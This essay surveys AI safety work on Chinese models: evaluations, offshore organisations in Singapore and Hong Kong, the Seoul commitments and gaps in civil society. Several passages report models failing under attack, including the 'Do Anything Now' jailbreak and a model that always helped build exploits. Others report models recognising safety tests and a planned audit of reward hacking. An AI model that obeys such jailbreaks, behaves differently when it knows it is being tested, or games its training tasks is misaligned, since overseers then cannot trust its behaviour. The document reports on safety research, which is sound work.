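Concordia AI's results agree with the foreign ones on the main points, which suggests that the foreign results aren't mainly propaganda. In its risk monitor, Concordia AI rated OpenAI's and Anthropic's models the safest, and both companies also lead the Future of Life Institute's index and FAR.AI's ranking. When DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to assess V4 Pro, it too found that the safeguards failed under attack. Concordia AI and CAISI both placed the model's capabilities below those of the best American models, though Concordia AI tested the August version for dangerous capabilities and CAISI tested the April version for general ability.

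This agreement is fairly persuasive because the methods differ so much. One organization averages experts' opinions of companies, another tries to break safeguards, and a third asks dozens of models the same questions. They may still miss some of the same problems, since they all draw on an approach to safety testing that Western groups largely developed.

They agree much less about how the Chinese companies rank, mostly because they test different ones. The index puts Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud narrowly ahead of DeepSeek. Concordia AI's first report drew attention to a steep rise in biological risk from Tencent's models, but neither the index nor CAISI's main evaluations cover those models. Foreign assessments would therefore give a Chinese hospital very little help in choosing between Tencent and Alibaba.

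### Whether anyone changed course

Foreign testing has probably improved some American models. FAR.AI found in 2025 that several leading models would try to persuade people to accept extremist and other harmful ideas when asked, and it told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, later versions made far fewer attempts, in some cases by more than 50 percentage points. The companies may have been working on the problem already, but the sequence is at least what one would expect if the criticism helped. (FAR.AI is in the same country as all three, and people there know people at the companies.)

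There is no equally good Chinese example. The clearest response to the index came from Z.ai, which answered the survey, while Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not. Its answers made public some information that the company might otherwise have kept private. But Z.ai has been in every edition of the index since the first in 2024, and by June 2026 it still had not published a safety framework.

Chinese developers became more careful in the autumn of 2026. Tencent and DeepSeek arranged outside tests, and Thorbecke reports that Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro and that Z.ai carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages. A few months earlier, CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop exploits, which may have contributed to Z.ai's caution.

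But too much else happened in those months to be sure the foreign grades were the cause. Xi called for better safeguards in July, Beijing added loss of control to its national framework in September, and officials then announced plans for legislation. Thorbecke credits pressure at home and the debate abroad about existential risk, and doesn't mention any foreign grade. Inferential Gap argues that the safety thinking of Tang Jie, Z.ai's co-founder, owes a lot to American AI leaders, and notes that Tang referred to American companies' delayed releases. So the actions of Z.ai's foreign competitors may well have influenced it more than the grades did.

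Repeating CAISI's ten exploit tasks on GLM-5.3 would be more informative than the timing. If the new model refused them, Z.ai would at least have fixed the fault CAISI found, whether or not it said why. The fix would not change GLM-5.2, which people can keep running indefinitely.

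## Whether Singapore and Hong Kong can serve as bases

Singapore and Hong Kong look like a compromise between California, where evaluators rarely meet the people who build Chinese models, and Beijing, where they can work only as long as officials tolerate them. A founder in either city can register a nonprofit without a government sponsor, accept an American grant and invite mainland researchers to a workshop a few hours away.

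Singapore has attracted several safety organizations, and some of them do useful work on Chinese models. Hong Kong is closer to Chinese developers but has little more than volunteers and university centers, and its national security laws give foreign-funded groups an obvious reason to hesitate before setting up there. Being based in either city does not give evaluators access to the inside of a Chinese company.

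### Registering, hiring and visiting

The usual legal form for a nonprofit in both cities is a company limited by guarantee. It has members instead of shareholders, and each member promises to pay a small sum if the company closes with debts. Sun's *AI Governance Exchange (focus on China, AI safety), Seed Funding* budgeted $5,000 to set one up in Singapore for a two-person group that wanted to connect Chinese and Western safety researchers. This included $2,000 for incorporation and legal advice and $1,500 for a nominee director, because a Singapore company needs at least one director who lives there.

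| | Singapore | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Government sponsor | Not needed | Not needed |
| Foreign grants | Generally allowed, with extra rules for political groups | Generally allowed, but security laws cover some foreign-funded activity |
| Work visas | Points system and a minimum salary | Several schemes, some without a job offer |
| Languages | English, with Mandarin widely spoken | Cantonese and English, with Mandarin common |
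| Short visits from the mainland | No visa for up to 30 days | Exit permit from mainland authorities |

Charity status is a separate step, and a group can operate in Singapore or Hong Kong without it. Singapore generally expects a charity to benefit mainly people in Singapore, which could be a problem for a group concerned with China. Hong Kong exempts charities from tax under section 88 of its tax law.

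Salaries are the larger cost in Singapore. Most foreign professionals need an Employment Pass, which has required a salary of at least S$5,600 a month since January 2025, and more for older applicants. If the ten Beijing researchers in the earlier example moved there with their $1 million grant, minimum salaries alone would cost S$1.34 million over two years, slightly more than the grant. The grant could perhaps cover six people, an office and some computing power. Hong Kong has no such fixed minimum, and a graduate of Tsinghua or Fudan can apply for its Top Talent Pass before finding a job.

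Singapore watches foreign influence closely. A 2021 law lets the authorities designate people and organizations as politically significant and make them report foreign donations. In 2017 the government expelled Huang Jing, a Chinese-born American professor, saying that he had worked with a foreign country to influence Singapore's policy, which he denied. These measures protect Singapore's own politics, so they pose little risk to a laboratory that tests DeepSeek's models.

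### Hong Kong's security laws

Hong Kong has its own courts and company law, and an internet largely free of mainland censorship, but two security laws limit what a nonprofit can safely do. Beijing imposed the first in June 2020. It punishes secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces with up to life in prison. Hong Kong's legislature passed the second in March 2024, adding an offense of external interference that carries up to 14 years. Under that law, state secrets can include information about China's scientific and technological development if disclosing it would probably endanger national security.

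The best-known civil society group to close under pressure was the Hong Kong Alliance, which organized the annual vigil for the victims of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. In August 2021 police called it a foreign agent and demanded information about its members and finances. The Alliance refused, and disbanded the next month. Courts convicted three of its leaders for the refusal. Hong Kong's highest court overturned the convictions in March 2025, more than three years after the group disbanded, because prosecutors had not proved that it was a foreign agent. The city's largest teachers' union and an independent trade union federation also dissolved in 2021, and Amnesty International announced that it would close its two offices there.

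All of these groups were political or worked on rights, and no AI safety group is known to have gotten into trouble under either law. Testing a downloaded model and publishing the score should be fairly safe. It would be riskier to publish what an engineer in Shenzhen had said about an unreleased model, or to accept American money for a campaign against a central government policy. The 2024 law's public-interest defense for disclosing secrets is narrow, and few small groups could afford to test it in court.

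AI Safety Hong Kong's *Preparing for AGI* (2026) announced the launch of a volunteer group that April. Its monthly reading groups draw 20 to 25 people, some of whom cross the border from Shenzhen. In a later funding application, AI Safety Hong Kong said it had raised no money and its organizers were paying the costs themselves. It asked for $20,000 to $85,000. The middle option, $60,000, would pay for full incorporation and an application for charity status, among other things.

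The application also states that the group's policy work goes through official consultations and that none of its activities breaks national security law, assurances that a reading group in Berkeley wouldn't need to give. The organizers also worry that they may remain a small English-speaking circle that never reaches the mainland industry.

Hong Kong has few other candidates. The University of Hong Kong runs an AI governance hub whose mission includes dialogue on US-China coordination, but it is a university body. AI Safety Asia, a nonprofit whose founder has ties to Hong Kong, focuses on Southeast Asia, and Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Asia (AISA)* lists it in Manila. Luminate's *DotAsia Foundation* records a $110,000 grant for its work in 2025.

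A commentator in China-US Focus wants Hong Kong to become a "buffer zone" where American AI companies open research offices and compare practices with mainland firms. That would be valuable, but *Hong Kong’s Cutting Edge in the World of AI Power* (2026) notes that OpenAI doesn't even offer its products there.

### The Singapore AI Safety Hub

The strongest example of an offshore base is the Singapore AI Safety Hub, or SASH. It opened in early 2025 as a shared office and events space, and the first members to present their work included people from FAR.AI and other Western safety groups, according to its launch party notice. It registered as a company limited by guarantee in December 2025, according to Scam.SG, which republishes company records.

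SASH has since grown quickly. According to *Head of Operations*, a job notice that closed in October 2026, it had the equivalent of 10 full-time employees, up from 1.2 the previous December, and expected to have 20 within a few months. Its income doesn't seem to be public, and the notice doesn't name its funders. Although SASH is the leading Singapore group, it is only partly based there. Its founder, Miro Plueckebaum, who once worked for ByteDance, now lives mainly in London, where SASH is setting up a British charity called Seabridge AI.

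SASH's testing arm is Neo Research, which found in June 2026 that Chinese models increasingly recognize safety tests. SASH plans to turn it into a separate company. Neo Research used an Anthropic test in which a model faces a fictional threat to its goals or continued operation. On test awareness, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 scored 39% and DeepSeek's V4 Pro 17%, compared with nearly 80% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. The low DeepSeek score isn't very reassuring, because the researchers attributed it to weaker reasoning. V4 Pro also failed to resist "Do Anything Now", a three-year-old prompt that tells a model to ignore its safety training, although The Next Web reports that models from Alibaba and Moonshot resisted it.

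This is good work, but Neo Research could have done it almost anywhere with an internet connection. SASH describes Neo Research as Asia's first independent frontier safety evaluator, which is hard to reconcile with the risk monitor that Concordia AI was already running from Beijing in 2025.

Singapore's location probably matters more for training. SASH's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship applications open* advertised a residential program from September 21 to December 4, 2026, with mentors from Tsinghua, Fudan, Concordia AI, Oxford and FAR.AI. Fellows would receive S$5,000 a month, housing, travel and up to $30,000 of computing power per project. The computing allowance is about twice the yearly value of a typical early-career grant for a mainland scientist. A young researcher from Shanghai could spend the autumn on a risky project without giving up an existing position, although the program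 is much too short to replace a career.

SASH has also built a portable device to demonstrate inference verification, or checking what computation an AI system has actually run. If China and the United States ever agreed to limit some uses of AI, each would want a way to check the other's compliance. SASH has shown the device to policymakers and AI company employees from both countries. An American or Chinese government laboratory might have found it harder to reach both audiences.

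In July 2026, FAR.AI opened an office in Singapore, its first outside the United States (*FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore*, 2026). The office gives FAR.AI better contacts in Asia but doesn't expand what it is free to do, since it could already test Chinese models from California.

### Concordia AI's second office

Concordia AI has an office in Singapore, but its opening date, headcount and legal form don't seem to be public. At least one employee, Jonathan Lee, works there. He previously held foreign affairs and defense posts in the Singapore government. Lee co-wrote Concordia AI's July 2025 report on AI safety in Singapore and presented it at an event with an official from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government's digital regulator, according to Luma.

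The office's known work is mostly international. Lee and Kwan Yee Ng served on the secretariat for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), alongside IMDA and the Future of Life Institute. The document followed a meeting that Singapore organized in May. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included people from CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

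Some of the research agenda's priorities would be uncomfortable for Chinese developers. It recommends testing open-weight models before release by deliberately retraining them to cause harm, and giving independent third parties secure access for some evaluations. An Alibaba employee contributed to the agenda, which recommends more than Chinese law requires. Alibaba has not promised to do either, since the document only sets out research priorities and contributors needn't support every line.

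The Singapore government deserves much of the credit for that guest list. A ministry think tank such as CAICT can accept an invitation from a friendly state much more easily than one from a small nonprofit with American donors. Independent groups helped write the document, but they did so at a meeting the government hosted.

### Scientists' meetings without a nearby base

The Safe AI Forum, an American nonprofit, runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring senior Chinese and Western scientists together to agree on joint statements. The forum began as a project under FAR.AI's legal and financial umbrella and had become independent by May 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

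The founding scientists were Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. They have met five times: near Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, in Shanghai in 2025 and in London in April 2026. In Beijing, participants agreed on "red lines" for AI systems, such as copying themselves without human approval or helping to develop weapons. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin* (2026), the London statement warned that within a year, groups with little technical skill might be able to use some cyberattack methods that only states now have.

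Two of the five meetings took place in mainland China and none in Singapore or Hong Kong. The organizers needed Chinese scientists senior enough to attend safely and mainland hosts such as Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and an office in either city would have been a poor substitute for them.

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War helped prepare the way for nuclear treaties. So far, the comparison overstates what the dialogues have achieved. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that this kind of research cooperation has survived political hostility well, but its results rarely reach policymakers.

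### What still has to happen on the mainland

Offshore groups can train people, hold meetings, fund researchers abroad and test open-weight models. They have much more trouble with work that needs a Chinese company, a mainland payroll or a regulator's trust.

A Singapore evaluator could test an unreleased model only if the developer let its staff in or sent the model abroad. The Chinese government has become sensitive about such transfers. Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. China's commerce ministry then said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology, and Manus and Meta have since separated. A small testing group has much less to sell than Manus did, but a developer's lawyers would probably still consider the case before sending the group unreleased weights.

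China's Overseas NGO Law applies to nonprofits from both Singapore and Hong Kong, so they cannot simply hire staff in Beijing. A commercial parent company could employ staff through a mainland subsidiary, but they would then be working under the same authorities that the founders had moved to avoid.

Advising regulators from outside is harder still. The scientists whom the Carnegie Endowment credits with CnAISDA worked inside China, and Concordia AI sits on standards committees as a Beijing organization. A Singapore group can send officials a paper, but it is unlikely to be present when they decide which tests to require.

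### Does distance protect independence?

Sun argues that a Singapore base makes a group independent of both the American and Chinese governments, and lets it take on projects too sensitive for Chinese organizations. The claim of independence is mostly true legally, since no Chinese sponsor can close a Singapore company or block its grants. But a group that moves offshore to accept American money becomes dependent on American donors, and Chinese officials may see it as little different from an American group.

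According to China Focus, Chinese institutions' closeness to the state gives them influence at home, but Western researchers can't always tell whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent opinion. A group that moves to Singapore can expect more trust abroad and less influence in Beijing. It can still keep in contact with Chinese academics. SASH works with professors at leading Chinese universities, and speakers at the launch of Tsinghua's safety hub mentioned SASH as one of the examples they were following, according to The Cognitive Revolution. There is no public sign that a Chinese developer has given SASH access to an unreleased model.

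Working outside the mainland also protects some people more than others. A foreign researcher in Singapore can publish a harsh finding and go home. A Chinese colleague may have parents in Wuhan, hope for a job at Fudan, or need mainland co-authors for the next paper. Chinese staff might therefore still leave things out, even though the Singapore company itself would be safe.

Concordia AI is a useful test of Sun's claim because it could publish from either city, and it has published its unflattering results on Chinese models as a Beijing organization. So far, technical criticism hasn't required a base outside mainland China. Singapore should matter more for work that Concordia AI avoids, such as publicly campaigning for the Chinese government to stop the open release of the country's most capable models, but no group based there is known to have tried this.

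## Which jobs remain undone

Concordia AI, Fangcun, several universities and a few foreign groups already test many of the important Chinese models that anyone can download, so the gap in testing is fairly small. The larger gap is in the other work that Western nonprofits do, which includes paying for research nobody else will fund, embarrassing companies that break their promises, helping employees who think their employer is doing something dangerous, campaigning over laws, and keeping public records of what has gone wrong.

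Judging China by a list of what Western groups do could be unfair. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) follows up a post titled "The Western AI safety playbook doesn't transfer to China". Anyone who looks in China only for copies of Western organizations may overlook other people doing the same work, most likely regulators, professors and journalists.

| Job | Regulator | Professor | Journalist |
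|---|---|---|---|
| Backing unpopular research for years | Only once it fits policy | Yes, with a secure post and a cheap project | No |
| Naming companies that break promises | Yes, if they broke Chinese law | Yes, but few have tried | Yes, if officials don't object |
| Helping employees who report danger | Can take the report and act on it | Informal advice | Limited |
| Campaigning over rules | Writes the rules | Mostly by advising officials | Limited |
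| Recording incidents openly | Collects reports but publishes few | Yes, from public material | Until censors step in |

### The promises made in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Four more companies joined later, including MiniMax and 01.AI, bringing the total to 20, three of them Chinese. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek did not sign.

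Each signer promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company had to state what level of severe risk it would consider intolerable, how it would notice a model getting close to that level, and what it would do then. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below its own threshold.

None of the three Chinese companies is known to have published a framework. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none had fulfilled the commitments, and Labenz said the same on The Cognitive Revolution in summer 2026. Z.ai has taken some related steps, such as security reviews of GLM 5.3. MiniMax has kept releasing models, apparently without saying which risks would make it stop. Around the time of the Paris deadline, 01.AI mostly stopped training its own biggest models and began building business products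 on other companies' models. A framework from it would now have little to cover.

By METR's count, 12 companies had published a framework by the end of 2025. That left eight signers without one, including five non-Chinese companies.

But outside groups publicly criticized some Western companies that fell short. xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit but missed its own deadline for the final version. The Midas Project, a small American watchdog group, pointed this out, reporters covered it, and xAI published the final version about three months late. In an August 2025 letter organized by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of its safety tests.

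Inside China, most of the known pressure came from CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, and concerned a different set of commitments. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that 17 Chinese companies, including all three Seoul signers, endorsed these domestic commitments in December 2024. They agreed to fund dedicated safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, become more transparent, and support research on frontier safety. CAICT then asked them to report by March 15, 2025 on how they had organized their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as references.

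This request was more direct than any the Midas Project could make, and it came from a body that companies have good reason to answer. But the companies were to report to CAICT, which wanted to compile good practices rather than publish a list of failures. The domestic text also puts less emphasis on thresholds, so a company could comply with it fully without saying what would make it hold back a model. Nobody in China seems to have publicly asked Z.ai or MiniMax what happened to the framework they promised in Seoul.

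Labenz's best guess is that the frameworks are missing because companies see safety standards as the government's job. They talk to regulators every week, sometimes every day, and publishing their own standard might look like overstepping. This is plausible, particularly because the Seoul text left each company to decide for itself how much risk was too much. But it doesn't explain why three companies promised to do so in the first place. A simpler explanation is that signing had no downside and nobody they cared about checked whether they kept the promise.

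Chinese authorities publicly name companies that break privacy law, but nobody in China enforces the voluntary promises made in Seoul. In May 2025 a cybersecurity center linked to the police listed 35 apps that had collected personal data improperly, including the chatbots of Z.ai and Moonshot. The state broadcaster also exposes companies on a consumer-rights program every March, and in 2021 it named well-known brands whose shops were secretly recording customers' faces. Both can put more pressure on a company than an American watchdog group can by publishing on its website. But if officials don't consider a broken voluntary promise their responsibility, someone else has to keep track of it.

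A professor could compare the companies' promises with their publications in a few days, since both are public. The comparison would be politically milder than Fudan's published tests of Chinese models because it would only measure companies against their own promises. This gap is therefore one of the easier ones to fill, and it is hard to blame on the law.

### Paying for an idea before it is respectable

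Labenz thinks the West's biggest advantage came much earlier, when AI safety was a fringe subject and a few philanthropists kept its researchers employed. He doubts the field would exist if it had needed government approval.

The history mostly supports him. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, one of the first organizations devoted to the dangers of superhuman AI, in 2000 with funding from Brian and Sabine Atkins, a couple who had made their money in the internet business. Peter Thiel, the investor, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, later gave it much more. Elon Musk did not give his $10 million for a wider program of safety research until 2015, so a handful of donors had to accept looking eccentric for about 15 years.

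The same circle also funded much of the AI development it feared. Thiel was an early investor in DeepMind and helped launch OpenAI, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round. Private donors can fund an unpopular idea without anyone's permission, which also means nobody can stop them from funding a bad one. People still dispute whether these donors made the world safer overall.

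China also got most of the results without paying for them. Labenz reports that researchers at the launch of Tsinghua's safety hub credited METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research on their slides, and that one large Chinese technology company has an AI agent summarize the American safety debate every day. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay on AI risks in January 2026, an influential Chinese account summarized it the next day. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) judged the summary faithful and earnest. Labenz thinks Chinese universities took up AI safety faster than American universities, but more slowly than American nonprofits.

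Borrowing works less well for problems that Western researchers have little reason to study. Labenz came across two, and one is the effect of Chinese open-weight models abroad. Chinese officials seem relaxed about open-weight models partly because they think they could remove a dangerous one at home by pressing cloud companies to drop it and tracking down illicit operators through their electricity use. No other government has that capacity, so a release that China might be able to reverse within its borders is permanent elsewhere. A Chinese group that spent five years studying these foreign effects would be doing unpopular but very useful work.

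Labenz also asked repeatedly for anyone researching whether Chinese philosophy could help shape an AI system's values, and found nobody. Anthropic has tried to shape the values of its model Claude with a written constitution. One professor told him that they were all engineers and none had studied the tradition. The idea may lead nowhere, but testing it would cost very little, and it's odd that apparently nobody in China is paid to do so.

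A tenured professor could take up either question, but a lecturer with six years to earn a permanent post would be unwise to. State money tends to follow official interest, which is growing. jacquesthibs describes a November 2026 article in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, which warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Research on loss of control will probably be easier to fund after that, but topics that seem as strange now as loss of control did in 2005 will still have no sponsor.

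An older forum post, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, found only one group doing technical alignment research in China. Its founder was paying for everything personally and hadn't managed to navigate the Western funding system. Rich Chinese people who might fund such work have reasons to avoid controversy. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, largely disappeared from public view for about five years after criticizing financial regulators. He was defending his own business, and a donor to AI research would probably provoke officials less, but his case doesn't encourage wealthy people to become known for unusual opinions.

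### Employees who see something dangerous

On September 9, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) shows the post with 170 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI might kill everyone, though he thought the company was trying its best. Coxon could speak out without a nonprofit because he had a social media account and could reasonably expect not to be arrested.

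Outside help matters more for employees with something specific to disclose. In 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticized the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, refused to sign. A Vox journalist obtained the documents, OpenAI dropped the practice, and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig advised a group of current and former employees for free. A reporter and a professor did more in this case than any safety nonprofit, so China's lack of such nonprofits may not be the most important factor.

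Chinese regulators can do part of the job. Since December 2021 the national market regulator has offered up to 1 million yuan for reports of serious violations, with extra encouragement for insiders. An engineer who knew that a company had falsified a required safety assessment could report it to the authorities, who have much more power to act than Lessig does. Reporting a danger is harder when it violates no rule or when local officials would rather not hear about it. In December 2019 Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues in a private chat about a dangerous new infection, and police reprimanded him for spreading rumors. Li died of the disease in February 2020. Police withdrew the reprimand in March, after investigators from Beijing found it improper.

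AI company employees sometimes speak publicly. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu that went viral in September. Liu described continuing to work in a "cruel arms race" that would probably end his own specialty, and broke off one passage because he worried about the censors. He was frank about the industry, but the companies he said he distrusted were Anthropic and OpenAI, not his employer. His post is evidence that an engineer can discuss the race in public, but we can infer little from it about what would happen to one who reported that DeepSeek had ignored a failed test.

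China lacks an adviser, independent of both the employer and the state, who can tell a frightened engineer what the law allows before anyone else knows there is a problem. An employment lawyer could do some of this, but few would understand the technical complaint. An engineer might also reasonably doubt that a university with a joint company laboratory would keep the complaint private.

### Campaigning for and against rules

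Human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang makes the broadest argument that China loses something without independent groups. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, published on the legal website Lawfare, Wang (2026) contrasts the many groups that fight over American AI policy with China's state-run process. Chinese experts can advise and citizens can complain online, but they don't form "independent centers of pressure". In one survey, 69% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. Wang warns against taking the Chinese figure at face value, because censors remove some criticism and people can't organize around what remains.

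Wang's clearest case is Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua. Lao criticized facial recognition on Beijing's subway in 2019 and later warned that a proposed national internet identity system would greatly expand state control. Authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her.

Another law professor, Guo Bing, had much more success. He sued a Hangzhou wildlife park in 2019 for requiring visitors to scan their faces, and the courts ordered the park to delete his data. In 2021 the Supreme People's Court issued national guidance on facial recognition cases. Guo had challenged a company's use of the technology, while Lao had challenged the state's. Wang is therefore right about organized political pressure, but individuals in China can sometimes get a rule changed by first challenging a private company.

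Professors also influence AI rules from inside the system. Two groups of Chinese legal scholars published their own drafts of a national AI law in 2023 and 2024, and the Carnegie Endowment saw signs in a speech by Xi that the scientists behind CnAISDA might be shaping the leadership's thinking. Few American campaigners can show comparable influence. But advisers have influence only while officials want their advice, and an adviser who loses an argument has to drop the subject or risk losing access.

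American groups can keep campaigning after their government rejects their position. According to Lee, in September 2026 President Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy". Groups that favored stricter rules still spent heavily in that autumn's elections. A Chinese nonprofit could hardly have continued a public campaign for a slowdown after China's foreign ministry had called the idea fearmongering.

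Chinese companies do lobby. Labenz describes how officials once proposed requiring AI output to be accurate, then relaxed the requirement after developers explained that nobody could guarantee accuracy. The change was sensible, but it also shows the developers' influence. They talk to the regulator constantly, while people who might want stricter rules have mainly the public comment period. Washington has this imbalance too, but the companies' opponents there can at least hire lobbyists. In Beijing, the officials themselves have to represent everyone who lacks access.

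### Keeping a record of what went wrong

Beijing takes AI emergencies seriously in its official plans and rules. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* notes that the 2025 National Emergency Response Plan lists AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have also required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, some of which would presumably involve AI, within hours. The reports go to the authorities, who are the right recipients if the aim is to stop an ongoing attack.

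A public record of AI failures lets researchers look for patterns and lets a hospital check whether the model it is about to install has failed somewhere else. A small nonprofit in the United States maintains the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm caused by AI and so misses any harm the news doesn't cover. A Chinese version would miss more, because censors can remove news reports. People in Beijing told Labenz about a small plane that had hit a building in the city, and said that every mention had vanished from the Chinese internet. They were annoyed that they had to find out from abroad, but thought the government's wish to avoid panic was at least defensible.

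Rules on software flaws may further discourage disclosure. Since 2021 China has required makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days, and has restricted when people who find a flaw may publish it. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months, after one of the company's engineers told an American software foundation about a severe flaw, Log4Shell, and the company didn't promptly tell the ministry. An AI evaluator whose tests found a new software flaw would have to consider carefully whom to tell first.

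*RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) describes a new group's plan to examine the practice tasks that developers use to train AI agents. A program scores each attempt, and if the task has a flaw, the model can learn to exploit it instead of doing the work. CMLKevin and Sun say that two thirds of the tasks Xiaomi released with one of its models leaked information through the log of earlier code changes. The group hopes to place staff inside the developers and publish regular reports on the failures it sees.

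They describe themselves as young and are still asking for donations, so this is still only a plan. Its two halves may also conflict, since a developer that lets outsiders in will want a say over what those outsiders publish. But they estimate that each leading Chinese company has only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm, which would make even a small outside team useful. They also say they are on good terms with several developers, partly because developers' employees take their courses. If they raise the money and publish the reports, they will have filled part of this gap without waiting for a change in the law.

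A university professor with two students could fill more of this gap by recording AI failures reported in Chinese court judgments, company notices and newspapers, and saving copies of the sources before they disappeared. The record would miss whatever officials had already suppressed, and the university might ask them to remove the most embarrassing entries.

### What regulators can do and nonprofits can't

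China's lack of these nonprofits is less of a loss because the Western ones have little power. According to Labenz, Chinese regulators kept companies from launching competitors to ChatGPT for about six months in 2023 while officials wrote the standards. No nonprofit has ever imposed a comparable delay. In the best-known attempt, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 asked every developer to stop training the most powerful systems for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer stopped.

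Nonprofits' successes can also be temporary. METR helped invent the idea that a developer should publish in advance which dangerous capabilities would make it pause, and Anthropic was the first to adopt such a policy. Anthropic has since dropped its firmest commitments, and Labenz, quoting another writer, describes what is left as "trust us". *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* argues that the whole field is losing ground to token gestures of this kind. A Chinese official could fairly ask why Beijing should want organizations that spend years obtaining promises that companies then withdraw.

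Western groups are also less secure than they look. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its charitable fund had committed about $160 million, much of it to work on AI and other catastrophic risks. The fund's staff resigned and warned that they might be unable to honor the grants. The Alignment Research Center, to which METR then belonged, said it would return $1.25 million. A field with so few large donors can lose much of its budget in a week for reasons unrelated to its work. These groups also depend on developers for access, as METR found when OpenAI insisted on approving its summary.

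But regulators' power is useful only if they use it on the right problem. The 2023 delay mostly concerned what chatbots might say to the public, and officials had not yet required tests for bioweapons or loss of control. *Local detours on a narrow path* quotes Concordia AI's description of Chinese AI enforcement as "selective and uneven", with bursts of activity that follow political priorities. If Beijing made loss of control a reason to stop a launch, it could quickly do more than METR has done in three years. But nobody in China would be likely to campaign publicly if Beijing decided that a DeepSeek release was too important to delay, though a professor might object privately and Concordia AI might publish a bad score afterwards.
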